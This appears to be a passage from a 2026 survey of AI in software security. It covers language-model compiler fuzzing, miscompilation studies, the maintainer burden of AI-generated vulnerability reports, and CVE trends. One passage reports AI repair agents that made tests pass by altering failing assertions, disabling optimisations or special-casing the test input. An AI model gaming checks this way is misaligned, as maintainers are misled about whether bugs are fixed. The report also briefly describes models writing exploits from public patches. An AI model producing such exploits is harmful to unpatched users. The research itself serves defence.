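The two main kinds of compiler failure are crashes and miscompilations. In a crash, the compiler stops without producing a program. Many crashes are failed assertions, which are checks that developers add to stop the compiler when its internal data looks inconsistent. In a miscompilation, the compiler finishes normally but produces a wrong program. A crash report shows where the compiler stopped, while a miscompilation report contains at best an input that gives the wrong result.

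### When a compiler failure is a security flaw

A miscompilation can remove a safety check from a program whose source code is correct. Suppose a function rejects any length above 112 before copying data into a 112-byte buffer. If an optimisation miscalculates the maximum possible length as 112 or less, the compiler deletes the check as unnecessary, leaving a buffer overflow that nobody could find by reading the source. Compilers also delete some checks legitimately, because the rules of C let them assume that certain errors never happen. This can be just as dangerous, but the mistake is then in the source code.

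Most miscompilations probably affect something other than a safety check, such as the result of a calculation. Even a deleted check creates a vulnerability only if an attacker can supply the input it would have stopped.

A compiler crash is usually only a nuisance, because the person running the compiler normally wrote or chose the code. Services that compile strangers' code are an exception. Many projects automatically build proposed changes on machines that hold passwords or signing keys. *FeatureFuzz* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attacker could submit code that makes the compiler exhaust such a machine's resources or even run the attacker's commands. But an automatic build often runs the project's own scripts and tests, so an attacker who can change those may not need a compiler flaw. Compiler flaws therefore matter most where a service compiles untrusted code without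 running it.

### Two ways to detect a wrong result

In differential testing, a tool compiles the same program with different compilers or settings, runs each version on the same input and compares the results. If they differ, at least one version may be wrong. The test program must have only one correct result, because C leaves the effect of some operations undefined and compilers may handle those differently without being at fault. Differential testing also misses errors that every version shares.

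Translation validation tries to prove that the compiler's output means the same as its input. The best-known tool for LLVM is Alive2, which Lopes and Regehr describe in *Alive2 Part 2* as a formal verification framework for LLVM's optimisations. Like a bounded model checker, it uses a solver to search for a counterexample, here an input on which the optimised version of a function does something the original did not allow. If none exists, the optimisation was correct for that function, within a bound on loop iterations.

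Alive2 found 121 violations when its developers ran it on LLVM's tests, according to *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026). Some of the problems were in LLVM's language rules, and the project clarified ambiguous parts of its language reference as a result. The same paper studies Axon, a compiler written by a coding agent. Axon issues a certificate for each optimisation, and a checker that has been proved correct accepts or rejects it.

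Alive2 checks all inputs to a function, but someone still has to supply a function that exposes the bug. *Archer* (2026) uses language models to write such functions. One model turns a past LLVM fix into a general rule that an optimisation should follow, and another writes a small example that breaks the rule. The system keeps the example only if Alive2 confirms the error.

Agents can also look for mistakes by reading the compiler's code. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026), a compiler engineer describes spending more than $10,000 in one afternoon on agents that examined LLVM. The agents found hundreds of "plausible" bugs, including many miscompilations and at least one bug that Lebar considered quite serious. Most of these belong in the lowest category, suspected flaws. A few days later, Lebar estimated that a newer Claude model had cut the cost of finding each bug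 of at least medium severity to perhaps a fifth of what it had been, with a very wide margin of error.

### Fuzzing with language models

In 2024, Fuzz4All used a language model to write and alter test programs for compilers, and WhiteFox used language models to fuzz deep-learning compilers. These tools established the approach, but later ones have found many more crashes.

FeatureFuzz, which first appeared in January 2026, uses reports of past bugs to generate tests for compilers. A language model read reports of 18,158 GCC bugs and extracted about 74,000 "features", each a short description of something that helped cause a bug, with a code example. For each test, FeatureFuzz picks two features. A second model, which He and colleagues trained for this purpose, adds related features that connect them, and a third writes a program containing them all. If the program reaches new parts of the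 compiler, FeatureFuzz reuses the added features in later tests.

The models in FeatureFuzz follow a fixed procedure rather than acting as agents. They don't judge whether a result is a bug, because FeatureFuzz identifies bugs by checking for crashes.

In 72 hours, FeatureFuzz found 122 bugs, 60 in GCC and 62 in LLVM. Developers confirmed 106 as new and identified four as duplicates. Only 64 of the 122 affect the release builds that most people use. The other 58 appear only in builds with extra assertions switched on. The 64 comprise:

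| Failure in a release build | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Runtime faults, such as running out of stack space | 32 |
| Failed assertions | 22 |
| Memory-safety flaws | 9 |
| Arithmetic exception | 1 |

The nine memory-safety flaws are the strongest candidates for vulnerabilities. One is a use-after-free in GCC's code for assigning values to processor registers, and another is a write past the end of a block of memory in LLVM's C++ front end. He and colleagues confirmed these two with a memory checker but did not demonstrate an attack with any of the nine.

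In a separate 24-hour comparison with five runs per compiler, FeatureFuzz caused 167 distinct crashes. The next best tool, MetaMut, caused 60. Fuzz4All caused only 12 using the same model to write its programs, so the improvement over Fuzz4All came from how FeatureFuzz used the model. Combining features mattered most. In another test, the full version of FeatureFuzz found 129 crashes, and a version that combined features at random, without the specially trained model or coverage feedback, found 127. With one feature per program, it found only 51.

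Models can also write scripts that alter existing programs, instead of writing every test program themselves. *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (Liu, Legunsen and colleagues, 2025) used models to turn old bug reports into 587 small scripts of this kind. A conventional fuzzer then applied the scripts and produced about 6.7 million programs in 24 hours. Fuzz4All produced about 450,000 in 14 runs of the same length. The scripts led to 65 bug reports, of which developers confirmed or fixed 60. These bugs were also found through crashes, so neither study shows how well models find miscompilations.

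### Compilers for AI models

The best evidence on miscompilations comes from compilers that translate AI models for specialised chips. These compilers merge many mathematical operations into one to save time, which creates many opportunities for subtle errors. The only sign of a wrong result may be a model that trains badly or gives worse answers.

*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google tests XLA, the compiler for its TPU chips. XLA already had nearly 200,000 test cases, but miscompilations were still reaching users. Google first added a conventional program generator and differential tests on operations taken from real workloads, then large groups of agents.

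The agents read the compiler's code and write fuzzing tools aimed at particular parts of it. Other agents check whether each discrepancy the tools find comes from a real bug or an invalid test program. For each confirmed bug, an agent drafts a small fix and a test that fails without it, and another group of agents looks for errors in the fix. A compiler maintainer must approve every change.

By November 2026, this work had led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and another 103 fixes were under review. Most of the resolved bugs produced wrong results without warning. Cano and colleagues had steered the agents towards such bugs because the agents otherwise concentrated on easy crashes. The researchers do not say how many of the bugs came from the agents rather than the other methods, so the total does not measure the agents' ability alone. In one bug that the agents found and fixed, writing one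 element of an array also overwrote another.

The tests on real workloads flagged one of these bugs a few days before it made a customer's evaluation results collapse, but the fix was not ready in time. A second bug made another customer's search system lose about 30% of its top-ranked results.

PyTorch is a widely used framework for building AI models. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong results from its compiler account for about 19% of the framework's high-priority bug reports. The team tested five earlier testing tools on known bugs of this kind, and together the tools caught only 33.8% of them. The team then had a language model alter existing tests to resemble the conditions behind past bugs, which exposed 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 and gave 14 of them high priority.

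### Fixing LLVM

Agents have been less successful at repairing compilers, at least in the one study that included an expert's assessment. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 229 known bugs in LLVM's middle end. The agents were given a program that reproduced each bug, so they did not have to find it. They also had llvm-harness, a set of tools for building, debugging and testing LLVM.

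The best combination was GPT-5 with an agent designed for LLVM. Its fixes passed all the tests for 51.5% of the bugs, but an LLVM maintainer judged that it had resolved only 20.1%. Every other combination stayed below 15%. Some fixes stopped the crash by changing the assertion that had failed, but left the cause in place. Others switched off an optimisation or worked only for the test program.

GPT-5 resolved 24.6% of miscompilations and 18.1% of crashes, although fewer of its miscompilation fixes passed the tests. One likely reason is that Alive2 checked the miscompilation fixes, and a superficial change can stop a crash more easily than it can satisfy Alive2.

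A 20.1% success rate is low, but the task is hard for people too, since LLVM's reviewers accepted fewer than half of the human-written fixes for these bugs as first submitted. Only one maintainer gave the verdicts. None of the models is newer than 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. *LLVM-Bench* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a larger test, with 423 LLVM repair tasks. Google's experience with XLA suggests that agents can now produce acceptable compiler fixes, but Cano and colleagues do not report how many drafts failed.

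### Zero-knowledge virtual machines

A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly, which others can check without rerunning it. Some blockchain systems rely on such proofs to protect large sums of money. The proof covers the compiled program rather than its source code, so if the compiler makes a mistake, the machine can produce a valid proof of the wrong result.

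*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) examined whether known miscompilations affect two zero-knowledge virtual machines, SP1 and Jolt. Most programs for these machines are written in Rust, but reports of LLVM bugs usually include a test only in LLVM's intermediate form. The team therefore had an agent try to write a Rust program that exposed each of 124 known LLVM bugs, and it succeeded for 60. The team confirmed each success by comparing two compilers that differed only in whether they included the fix for that bug.

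Adding 28 bugs from the Rust project's own records brought the total to 88 test programs. The buggy compilers produced wrong results for 48 of them on SP1 and 46 on Jolt. Of the other 40 on SP1, the team could not test 12, and nine failed or never finished normally. In the remaining 19, the bug did not change the result, often because the machine lacks a processor feature the bug requires.

These programs were designed to expose bugs, so Tan and colleagues also looked at 13 real programs from ten SP1 projects. They tried to build each one with and without the fix for each of the 48 bugs, and succeeded for 552 of the 624 combinations. In 447 of these, or 81%, the two compiled programs were identical, so the bug could not have affected them. In another nine, only the layout differed. The remaining 96 pairs gave the same results on every input the team tried, though some programs were tested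 on only a handful.

Accidental harm therefore seems rare. Tan and colleagues are more concerned about deliberate misuse, because correct source code can still trigger a compiler bug, and reviewing or formally verifying the source would not reveal it. They conclude that projects should treat the compiler as part of their trusted computing base and track its known bugs. They also suggest building each change with a second compiler that contains recent fixes and investigating any difference.

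### How many findings are vulnerabilities

| Study | Findings | Main kind of failure | Evidence of a security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, GCC and LLVM | 122 reported, 106 confirmed | Compiler crash | Nine memory-safety flaws in release builds, no attack demonstrated |
| Cano and colleagues, XLA | More than 142 resolved | Wrong result | None given; treated as a reliability problem |
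| Li and colleagues, PyTorch | 23 confirmed | Wrong result | None given; treated as a reliability problem |
| Tan and colleagues, Rust and LLVM | 88 already known | Wrong result | 48 could lead to a valid proof of a wrong result |

Most of the new findings are, as far as is known, ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Nine of FeatureFuzz's findings (7%) are memory-safety flaws, and these matter mainly to services that compile untrusted code. The 339 flaws FM-Agent found in an AI-written C compiler are not known to be vulnerabilities.

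It is more useful to measure how many real programs each miscompilation bug affects than to count vulnerabilities. A single count would be misleading, because the same bug can be harmless in one program and remove a safety check from another. Google's agents estimate the number of affected programs for XLA by compiling important production models and checking whether they reach the faulty code. A similar check for an operating system kernel could show which compiler bugs its developers need to worry about.

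Fixing the compiler also does not fix programs it has already built. Developers have to recompile those programs and distribute the new versions, so a compiler fix can take even longer than a kernel fix to protect users.

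## What maintainers say about validity, workload and fixes

Maintainers have to decide whether each report a laboratory sends is correct and get fixes into the code. In 2025, they described most AI-written reports as worthless. By spring 2026, they said most described real bugs, but they were also receiving far more reports.

### From invented bugs to real ones

Greg Kroah-Hartman maintains the stable releases of Linux and has served on its security team since 2005. In an early post as gregkh, he wrote that the team was receiving about one AI-hallucinated report a week, which he considered "not bad overall". He also mentioned one real security bug whose finders had used an AI tool, checked the bug themselves and supplied a patch.

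According to Lbath and colleagues, about 5% of the reports the curl project received in 2025 proved valid. The project paid for accepted reports, which may have encouraged people to send in whatever a model produced. In January 2026, it announced the end of the rewards.

Willy Tarreau of the Linux security team, quoted in Willison (2026), gives the best figures on volume. About two years earlier, the team received two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week over the next year, an increase Tarreau attributes entirely to "AI slop". Since the start of 2026 the team has received five to ten a day, at least a tenfold rise in two years. But most of the new reports are correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

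Maintainers disagree slightly about when the change came. In March 2026 Kroah-Hartman said, "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," as quoted by InfoQ. A developer of systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines, dated the change to late 2025 in a discussion started by hanno (2026), a self-described sceptic about AI. The developer added that models do not understand complicated security rules, so they often wrongly report real bugs as security problems. hanno replied that people have the same difficulty.

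"Most reports are correct" can therefore mean that most describe a real bug, not necessarily a vulnerability. But according to *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026), Kroah-Hartman said in an August 2026 talk that a quarter to a third of what the best models report is false. Telling the real bugs from the false ones takes someone who knows the code well.

If that rate applied to the security list, five to ten reports a day would include roughly 9 to 23 false ones a week. In 2025 the list received about ten reports a week in total. The share of false reports has clearly fallen, but their number may have risen. A plausible false report also takes longer to reject than an obviously false one.

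Correct reports take even longer to handle than false ones, because work on a false report ends once the maintainer has checked the claim. Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, wrote on his blog (daniel.haxx.se) that the quality of reports was "way higher than ever before" and that he was spending almost all his days on security reports. For each correct report, he has to verify the claim, judge how much it matters, write a patch, find when the bug entered the code and write an advisory.

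### Duplicate reports

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds called the Linux security list "almost entirely unmanageable", in a message quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. He blamed "enormous duplication" by people using the same tools. Developers were spending their time forwarding reports to the right person or replying that someone had fixed the bug weeks earlier.

Tarreau says that duplicate reports, which had never appeared before, now arrive every day. One duplicate a day would be 10% to 20% of the five to ten daily reports. The real share is probably higher, but nobody on the team has published a count.

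Kroah-Hartman suspects that different users find the same bug because, once one user of a public model has found it, the provider's system passes the result on to others who ask similar questions. A reader of Samuel's summary offered a simpler explanation, that everyone makes the same kinds of requests to the same four or five models. That simpler explanation fits what Carlini's team saw at Anthropic, where agents searching separately could keep finding the same flaw.

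### CVE records for the kernel

At the end of August 2026, Kroah-Hartman published a slide showing the number of CVE records for each Linux release. Versions 6.9 to 6.19 averaged about 500 each, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). The count rose to about 1,000 for version 7.0 and passed 1,500 for version 7.2. The figure of nearly 2,000 in some headlines is a projection for version 7.3.

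The rise may be less steep than it looks. Kroah-Hartman's separate slides, *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, give about 100 CVE records a week for 2025 and a new release every eight or nine weeks, which makes 800 to 900 per release, well above 500. The weekly figure may include CVE numbers that the team assigned late to older fixes. Starting from 800 to 900, the count had not quite doubled by version 7.2.

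Linux CVE records mostly follow fixes, so the rising count largely measures how much developers have repaired and doesn't show that Linux has become less secure. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* attributes the rise mainly to people searching old code with AI tools.

TechSpot reports that the vast majority of the bugs are low priority or affect obsolete drivers and features that developers no longer recommend. But if nine in ten were minor, a release with 1,500 records would still include 150 that were not.

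Maintainers decided that some of the old code was not worth repairing. Earlier in 2026 they removed a batch of old drivers and all of the kernel's support for ISDN, a digital telephone standard. Together, these had accounted for dozens of CVE records. Removing the code also removes any flaws that nobody has found yet, but people who still own the affected devices must stay on an older kernel or stop using the hardware.

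Minor bugs still take up maintainers' time. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, wrote that his team was "completely overwhelmed". He estimated that AI had driven between a third and a half of the 648 patches the team handled for version 7.3. These were low-priority fixes, clean-ups and clarifications.

Kroah-Hartman expects about 18 busy months. In his view, language models are exposing a stock of old bugs that developers will then work through, as happened when fuzzers and static analysers were new. His slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, attribute the flood of reports to decades of neglect. Fuzzing is only a partly encouraging precedent, because most of syzbot's reports were still unfixed after 90 days.

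### Five in 89 and nine in ten

In April 2026 a researcher publicly claimed to have found 89 vulnerabilities in XAPI, the management software used with the Xen hypervisor. XAPI's developers found that only five (6%) were real. Most of the others came from a failure to read the documentation on what each kind of administrator may do, and several appeared to be AI hallucinations, according to the Xen security team's advisory, *Multiple RBAC issues in XAPI* (2026). By contrast, outside firms assessed 1,752 findings from Claude Mythos Preview, across many kinds of software, and confirmed 90.6% of them.

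At XAPI's rate, someone has to read about 18 claims to find one vulnerability. At the other rate, ten claims yield nine.

A stronger model may explain part of the gap, but the advisory does not name the model or tool behind the 89 claims. The date explains little, since results varied widely within 2025. In May, maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs reported by RepoAudit, an agent that audits source code, according to Lbath and colleagues, but only about 5% of the reports curl received that year were valid. Older models could therefore produce mostly valid reports when used in a carefully built system.

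Checking probably matters more. Mythos Preview's agents ran the software to test their suspicions, and another agent reviewed the reports. A crash is good evidence of a memory error, whoever finds it. The XAPI claims were about permissions, and a permissions test shows only that the software accepted a request. Whether it should have done so depends on the rules for each role, which are in documentation the researcher seems not to have read. Mjolnir, the system for testing roots of trust, avoided this problem by giving its agents a threat model and the project's own documents.

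The two batches also differed in who assessed them. Specialists reviewed the Mythos Preview findings, in many cases before a maintainer saw them, while the XAPI claims went straight to the public, leaving the developers to do all the sorting. Outside firms may also be more willing to call a finding a vulnerability than a project's own developers, who decide what their software is supposed to prevent. curl's maintainers, for example, decided that more than half of one Anthropic scanner's published reports were not vulnerabilities.

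Neither figure is typical. The XAPI advisory gives the number of failed claims partly to explain why there was no embargo. It says the researcher acted in bad faith and obstructed coordinated disclosure, and withholds credit for that reason. Kroah-Hartman estimates that the best models are correct two thirds to three quarters of the time, which is probably closer to what a competent user gets before further checking.

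The five real flaws were still worth finding because they affected every version of XAPI and, on systems that have administrators with limited rights, let those administrators gain full control. A team that had rejected the whole batch after the first dozen bad claims could easily have missed them.

### What share of reports get fixed

Lbath and colleagues compared the share of each disclosure programme's reports that maintainers had fixed. Big Sleep is Google's bug-finding agent, and OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that fuzzes open-source projects.

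| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% | Up to October 2026 |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% | Up to November 2026 |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% | Up to November 2026 |
| Anthropic, sent directly to maintainers | 3,216 | 165 | 5% | Up to November 2026 |
| Syzbot, without AI | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% | Within 90 days, 2019–2023 |
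| OSS-Fuzz, without AI | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% | Within 90 days, as of 2021 |

Big Sleep's reports are not necessarily four times as good as Patch the Planet's, because maintainers have had longer to deal with many of them. Big Sleep has sent a small number of selected reports since 2024, while Patch the Planet, the campaign by OpenAI and Trail of Bits, began only in June 2026. If maintainers fixed every report after exactly four months, and half of a programme's reports were less than four months old, its share of fixed reports would be 50% even though maintainers had ignored none of them.

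The syzbot and OSS-Fuzz figures are the shares of reports fixed within 90 days. The other figures include every fix made by a cutoff date, so older reports had more time to be fixed. The programmes also differ in the software they cover, the severity of the bugs and the share of reports that were valid.

A programme with a low share can also bring a large benefit. Maintainers have fixed about six times as many bugs from Patch the Planet as from Big Sleep. Even Anthropic's direct reports, which have the lowest share in the table, led to twice as many fixes as Big Sleep's. A programme can raise its share by reporting less, which helps maintainers but leaves flaws that an attacker might find.

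Lbath and colleagues suggest that how a report reaches the maintainer matters, though they caution that their figures can't establish this. The comparison between syzbot and OSS-Fuzz supports their suggestion. Both are Google fuzzers, neither relied on language models in the periods compared, and both figures use a 90-day limit. But OSS-Fuzz is part of the owners' normal workflow, while syzbot sends its reports to a large group of developers who must decide who will act. Kernel bugs may also be harder to fix.

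Maintainers fixed 25% of the Anthropic reports that a firm had reviewed first and 5% of those Anthropic sent directly. Review probably helped, since it removes false alarms and tends to make reports clearer. But part of the difference may be because the firm received more serious findings or because the direct reports are more recent.

### Linux's rules for reports

Linux developers have rewritten the bug reporting rules in the kernel documentation twice in 2026. The first change required people to treat AI-found bugs as public. The second, which Torvalds merged in November, tells finders to submit the fix through the ordinary public process without details of how to exploit the bug, and to send the full report and the means of reproducing the bug privately to the maintainers. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes the reasoning that secrecy "would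 protect nobody" when several people are finding the same bug.

This argument is good for bugs that several people have found, but a public fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Most users will not yet have installed the fix, and the K-REPRO test suggested that leaving out the description hinders an attacker's agent but doesn't stop it. A short period of secrecy would give better protection for a bug that only one person has found, but the finder can't tell whether anyone else has found it.

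The private list is now only for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users on correctly configured systems. People who are unsure may still write to it, because the team would rather look at a borderline case than miss a real vulnerability. A bug in a driver for very old hardware needs no private report if the driver has a single maintainer and nobody has changed the file for more than a year.

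The guide requires every report to name the exact kernel versions affected and include a way to reproduce the bug. AI-assisted reports get extra scrutiny. Reporters must test both the reproducer and any patch they propose, and stick to facts that others can verify. If the tool cannot produce a working reproducer, the guide says people should seriously question whether the report is valid. These rules shift the work of checking from a few maintainers to the many people sending reports. They will also hold back reports of some real flaws, since even purpose-built systems such as ReproCue can't reproduce every bug.

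Kroah-Hartman's team also filters reports by asking for a patch with each one. Someone who has worked out how to fix a bug usually understands it, although a model can now write a plausible patch for a bug that doesn't exist.

Linux's rules also ask contributors to label patches that AI tools helped to write. Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, asks whether anyone could identify such patches if their authors didn't disclose it, and whether it matters as long as the code is good. Enforcement depends on contributors' honesty, but even incomplete labelling would let developers compare how often labelled and unlabelled patches need correcting.

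### Reviewing changes before they reach users

AI can also examine new code before it enters the kernel. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, March 2026) announced a system that reviews every patch sent to the main Linux mailing list and several others. Google pays for the computing, and the system used Gemini 3.1 Pro at launch.

Gushchin tested the patch-review system Sashiko on 1,000 recent Linux bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. Linux fixes often carry a "Fixes:" tag naming the change that introduced the bug, so a tester can check whether a reviewer would have objected to that change. Sashiko found 53% of the bugs, according to LWN's *The Sashiko patch-review system*.

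Every bug in the sample had already got past human review, so the sample could not include bugs that people caught and Sashiko would have missed. The result shows that Sashiko adds something to human review, but it does not show that Sashiko is better than people at reviewing code. Catching half of the bugs that human reviewers now miss would still be a large improvement.

Sashiko's false alarm rate is less clear. Its documentation puts the rate within 20%, based on limited manual checks, and says that most of those false alarms are debatable. Wu and colleagues reported that only 9.3% of its written warnings were confirmed, but both figures could be right if developers leave most warnings unanswered. At least a third of the warnings in the ReproCue test were real.

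Sashiko's results also vary from run to run on the same patch, and it can help only if developers read its comments. Review at this stage still has a clear advantage because the patch's author has the code in mind and no user is running it yet, so there is no vulnerability to disclose or fix to deploy. This review doesn't address bugs that are already in the kernel.

### Expert review before reporting

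For old code, Patch the Planet starts each project with a conversation about what help the maintainers want. Trail of Bits engineers then check every security finding from the model by hand before sending it to the maintainers. They reproduce the evidence, compare the finding with the project's documentation and threat model, remove duplicates and correct the severity. They also write patches in the form the maintainers prefer. OpenAI says these checks are needed because its leading models still produce "a high volume of false positives".

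These steps address almost everything that went wrong with XAPI, but the bottleneck remains. Maintainers had fixed only 24% of the campaign's reports by November. Even when reviewers have made a report accurate, someone who knows the project still has to accept the change and release it.

Including a patch seems to help. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches from one programme (apparently Patch the Planet) that Lbath and colleagues examined. The programme may have written patches for the clearest bugs first, so the difference between 69% and 24% may exaggerate the benefit. Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders spend more on review and patches than on finding more bugs.

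### Patches written by AI

AI-written kernel patches have succeeded most clearly in backporting, which means adapting an existing fix to an older release. PortGPT, an open-source agent, backports fixes for Linux, and maintainers had merged its work by October 2025. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers accepted every kernel backport PortGPT's developers submitted. PortGPT can also run on open-weight models, so volunteers and small companies could use it without depending on an AI lab.

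Backporting a fix is easier than writing a new one because a person has already found the cause and decided on the remedy. The agent has to adapt the fix to an older release, where the code is different. Backporting is still valuable because many machines run older releases, and a fix in the main code doesn't protect them.

New fixes have a more mixed record. Linux maintainers merged a third of the fixes that BMC-Agent's developers proposed. Ten days after OpenAI's October scan, the main code contained fixes for 6% of the flaws the scan had found. Across open-source software in general, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes by October 2025.

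By November 2026 AI-written fixes had become a large part of kernel development. Torvalds said they drove most of the progress in the latest version, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. In BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports. This is better for maintainers than receiving mostly reports, since a patch is closer to a finished repair. But the volume is still a problem, as Kicinski's complaint was about patches.

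A merged patch may be incomplete, so it would help to know what share of AI-written kernel patches later needed a correction. Linux's "Fixes:" tags already provide most of the data needed to calculate this. If contributors labeled AI-assisted patches honestly, developers could compare that share with the share for human-written patches of similar size and difficulty.

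## Attackers and defenders in the public records

Maintainers and attackers can use the same AI agents, and security specialists disagree about who will benefit more. Public vulnerability records now cover most of 2026, enough to check some of these predictions against what happened.

### The case for each side

Defenders own the code, so they know what it is supposed to do and can scan it before release, when no user is exposed. They also need to fix each flaw only once. After that, attackers can't use the flaw against any machine that has the fix.

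Attackers need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to find every flaw that an attacker might. OpenAI spent $1.2 million to find 948 flaws in Linux, an average of about $1,280 each by Kovacs's figure, but an attacker with a similar model could stop after the first. One flaw is often not enough, though, because an outsider with a local privilege escalation flaw still needs another way to get into the system.

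A published fix also helps attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. K-REPRO reproduced 56 of 100 Linux flaws from their fixes, and Lbath and colleagues cite two demonstrations that produced working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview used public fixes to write exploits for browser engines within hours. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, developed attacks on six releases of Firefox using only information public when each release came out.

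Such attacks matter because many organisations install fixes late. Organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, according to Verizon figures cited by Lbath and colleagues. Sometimes users have no fix to install. On 27 October 2026 Anthropic announced that a model had written an exploit on its own for a use-after-free in Linux's TCP code, a flaw that lets a remote attacker run commands as administrator. The main kernel already had a fix, but Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux did not, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026). Nobody had reported attacks using the flaw by the end of October. Six other Linux flaws became public at about the same time, one with a working exploit and no merged fix, as Mascellino reported in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (2026).

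Attackers may also be able to use AI more freely than defenders. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) describes this argument by Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Chismon cites a maxim that all offensive problems are technical. Defence also involves deciding who may change a system and when. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender's agent can cause an outage by installing a faulty update or shutting down the wrong server. Chismon's NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, adds that defenders can do a lot to make such agents usable.

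The case that AI agents help defenders is strongest before software is released, while the case that they help attackers is strongest between a fix's publication and its installation. The balance therefore depends heavily on how quickly fixes reach machines. A cloud company that updates its servers within days can benefit when agents find many new kernel flaws, but the owner of a router that no longer receives updates can only be harmed.

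### Whether vulnerabilities run out

The security writer Bruce Schneier asked in 2014 whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each fix leaves attackers with noticeably fewer flaws to find, and defenders could use AI to remove most of them. If they are plentiful, an attacker who loses one flaw will find another.

*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a speech in which Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the Linux project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026. If developers kept fixing 1,000 a month while new code added 200, they would take about a year to clear a stock of 10,000 flaws, but more than ten years to clear 100,000. Nobody knows how many flaws Linux actually has or how quickly new code adds them.

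Research from before AI agents is mixed on whether software runs out of vulnerabilities to find. Vulnerabilities declined in OpenBSD, but one study that Lbath and colleagues cite found no clear depletion in mature software. In 2026, some practitioners expect the surge of findings to end once agents have searched existing code. Others argue that fixing bugs one at a time will never end it.

The number of new CVE records was still rising in October 2026, and Lbath and colleagues see no sign that flaws are running out in the code they could date. This is only weak evidence that flaws are plentiful. Even if flaws were sparse, better search tools would raise the number of new records at first, and it would fall only when few flaws were left to find.

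A codebase that one model has searched thoroughly may still contain many flaws that the next model can find. OpenAI's October scan of Linux, which used a newer model and a larger budget than its July scan, found nearly six times as many exploitable flaws. Running the same model repeatedly on a kernel while developers fix what it reports would directly test whether it runs out of flaws to find. If the number of new findings fell quickly, developers would at least know that they had removed most of what attackers with that model could find.

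### What Lbath and colleagues measured

Lbath and colleagues gathered 503 statements from laboratories, vendors, maintainers, government agencies and researchers. They drew seven common predictions from the statements and compared these predictions with public records to see what had changed in practice.

The study's main source was the CVE list of 31 October 2026, which has 304,028 records published since 2018. The study used each record's severity, issuer and any credited finder, and where possible dated the flaw by the software release that introduced it. It used Zero Day Initiative advisories and the public bug tracker of Google's Chrome browser for the time to fix, and collections of public exploits and a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for the time to attack.

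There were 89,749 new records from January to October 2026, 2.3 times the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count almost quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Records increased in every class of vulnerability and from about two thirds of the largest issuers. GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft accounted for two thirds of the increase.

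The records do not establish that AI caused the increase, though it is an obvious explanation. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 list an AI system as the finder. There were 268 such records in 2025 and 2,290 from January to October 2026, so they account for only about 4% of the increase. The true share is surely higher, because most records list no tool and more than half list no finder. But an issuer can also publish more records by changing its rules or clearing a backlog, and growing interest in security may have brought in more people who search by older methods.

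The number of records that vendors and projects issue for their own software rose 2.8 times, compared with 1.6 times for records from third parties such as bug bounty programmes. Before 2026, the number of vendor records had never grown by more than 1.3 times in a year. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far. The increase supports the case that AI favours defenders, but vendors also issue records for flaws that outsiders report to them, so it does not show that vendors found the flaws themselves.

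Many outsiders started finding flaws. The number of distinct credited finders rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70% of the credits in 2026 went to finders with no earlier credit. That share had been falling since 2022 and was 51% in 2025. Some "new" finders may be experienced people using a different name, but this is unlikely to explain such a sharp reversal. AI probably lets more people find vulnerabilities, and some of them could be attackers, who would not appear in the credits.

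### More severe flaws, and older ones

The share of records rated Critical or High rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. Lbath and colleagues still find a rise when they compare only the same issuers or the same types of flaw. With the mix of issuers held fixed, the share had already been rising by about four percentage points a year since 2023, so part of the latest increase may continue an older trend. Records that credit AI were about as likely to be rated Critical or High as other records from the same issuers.

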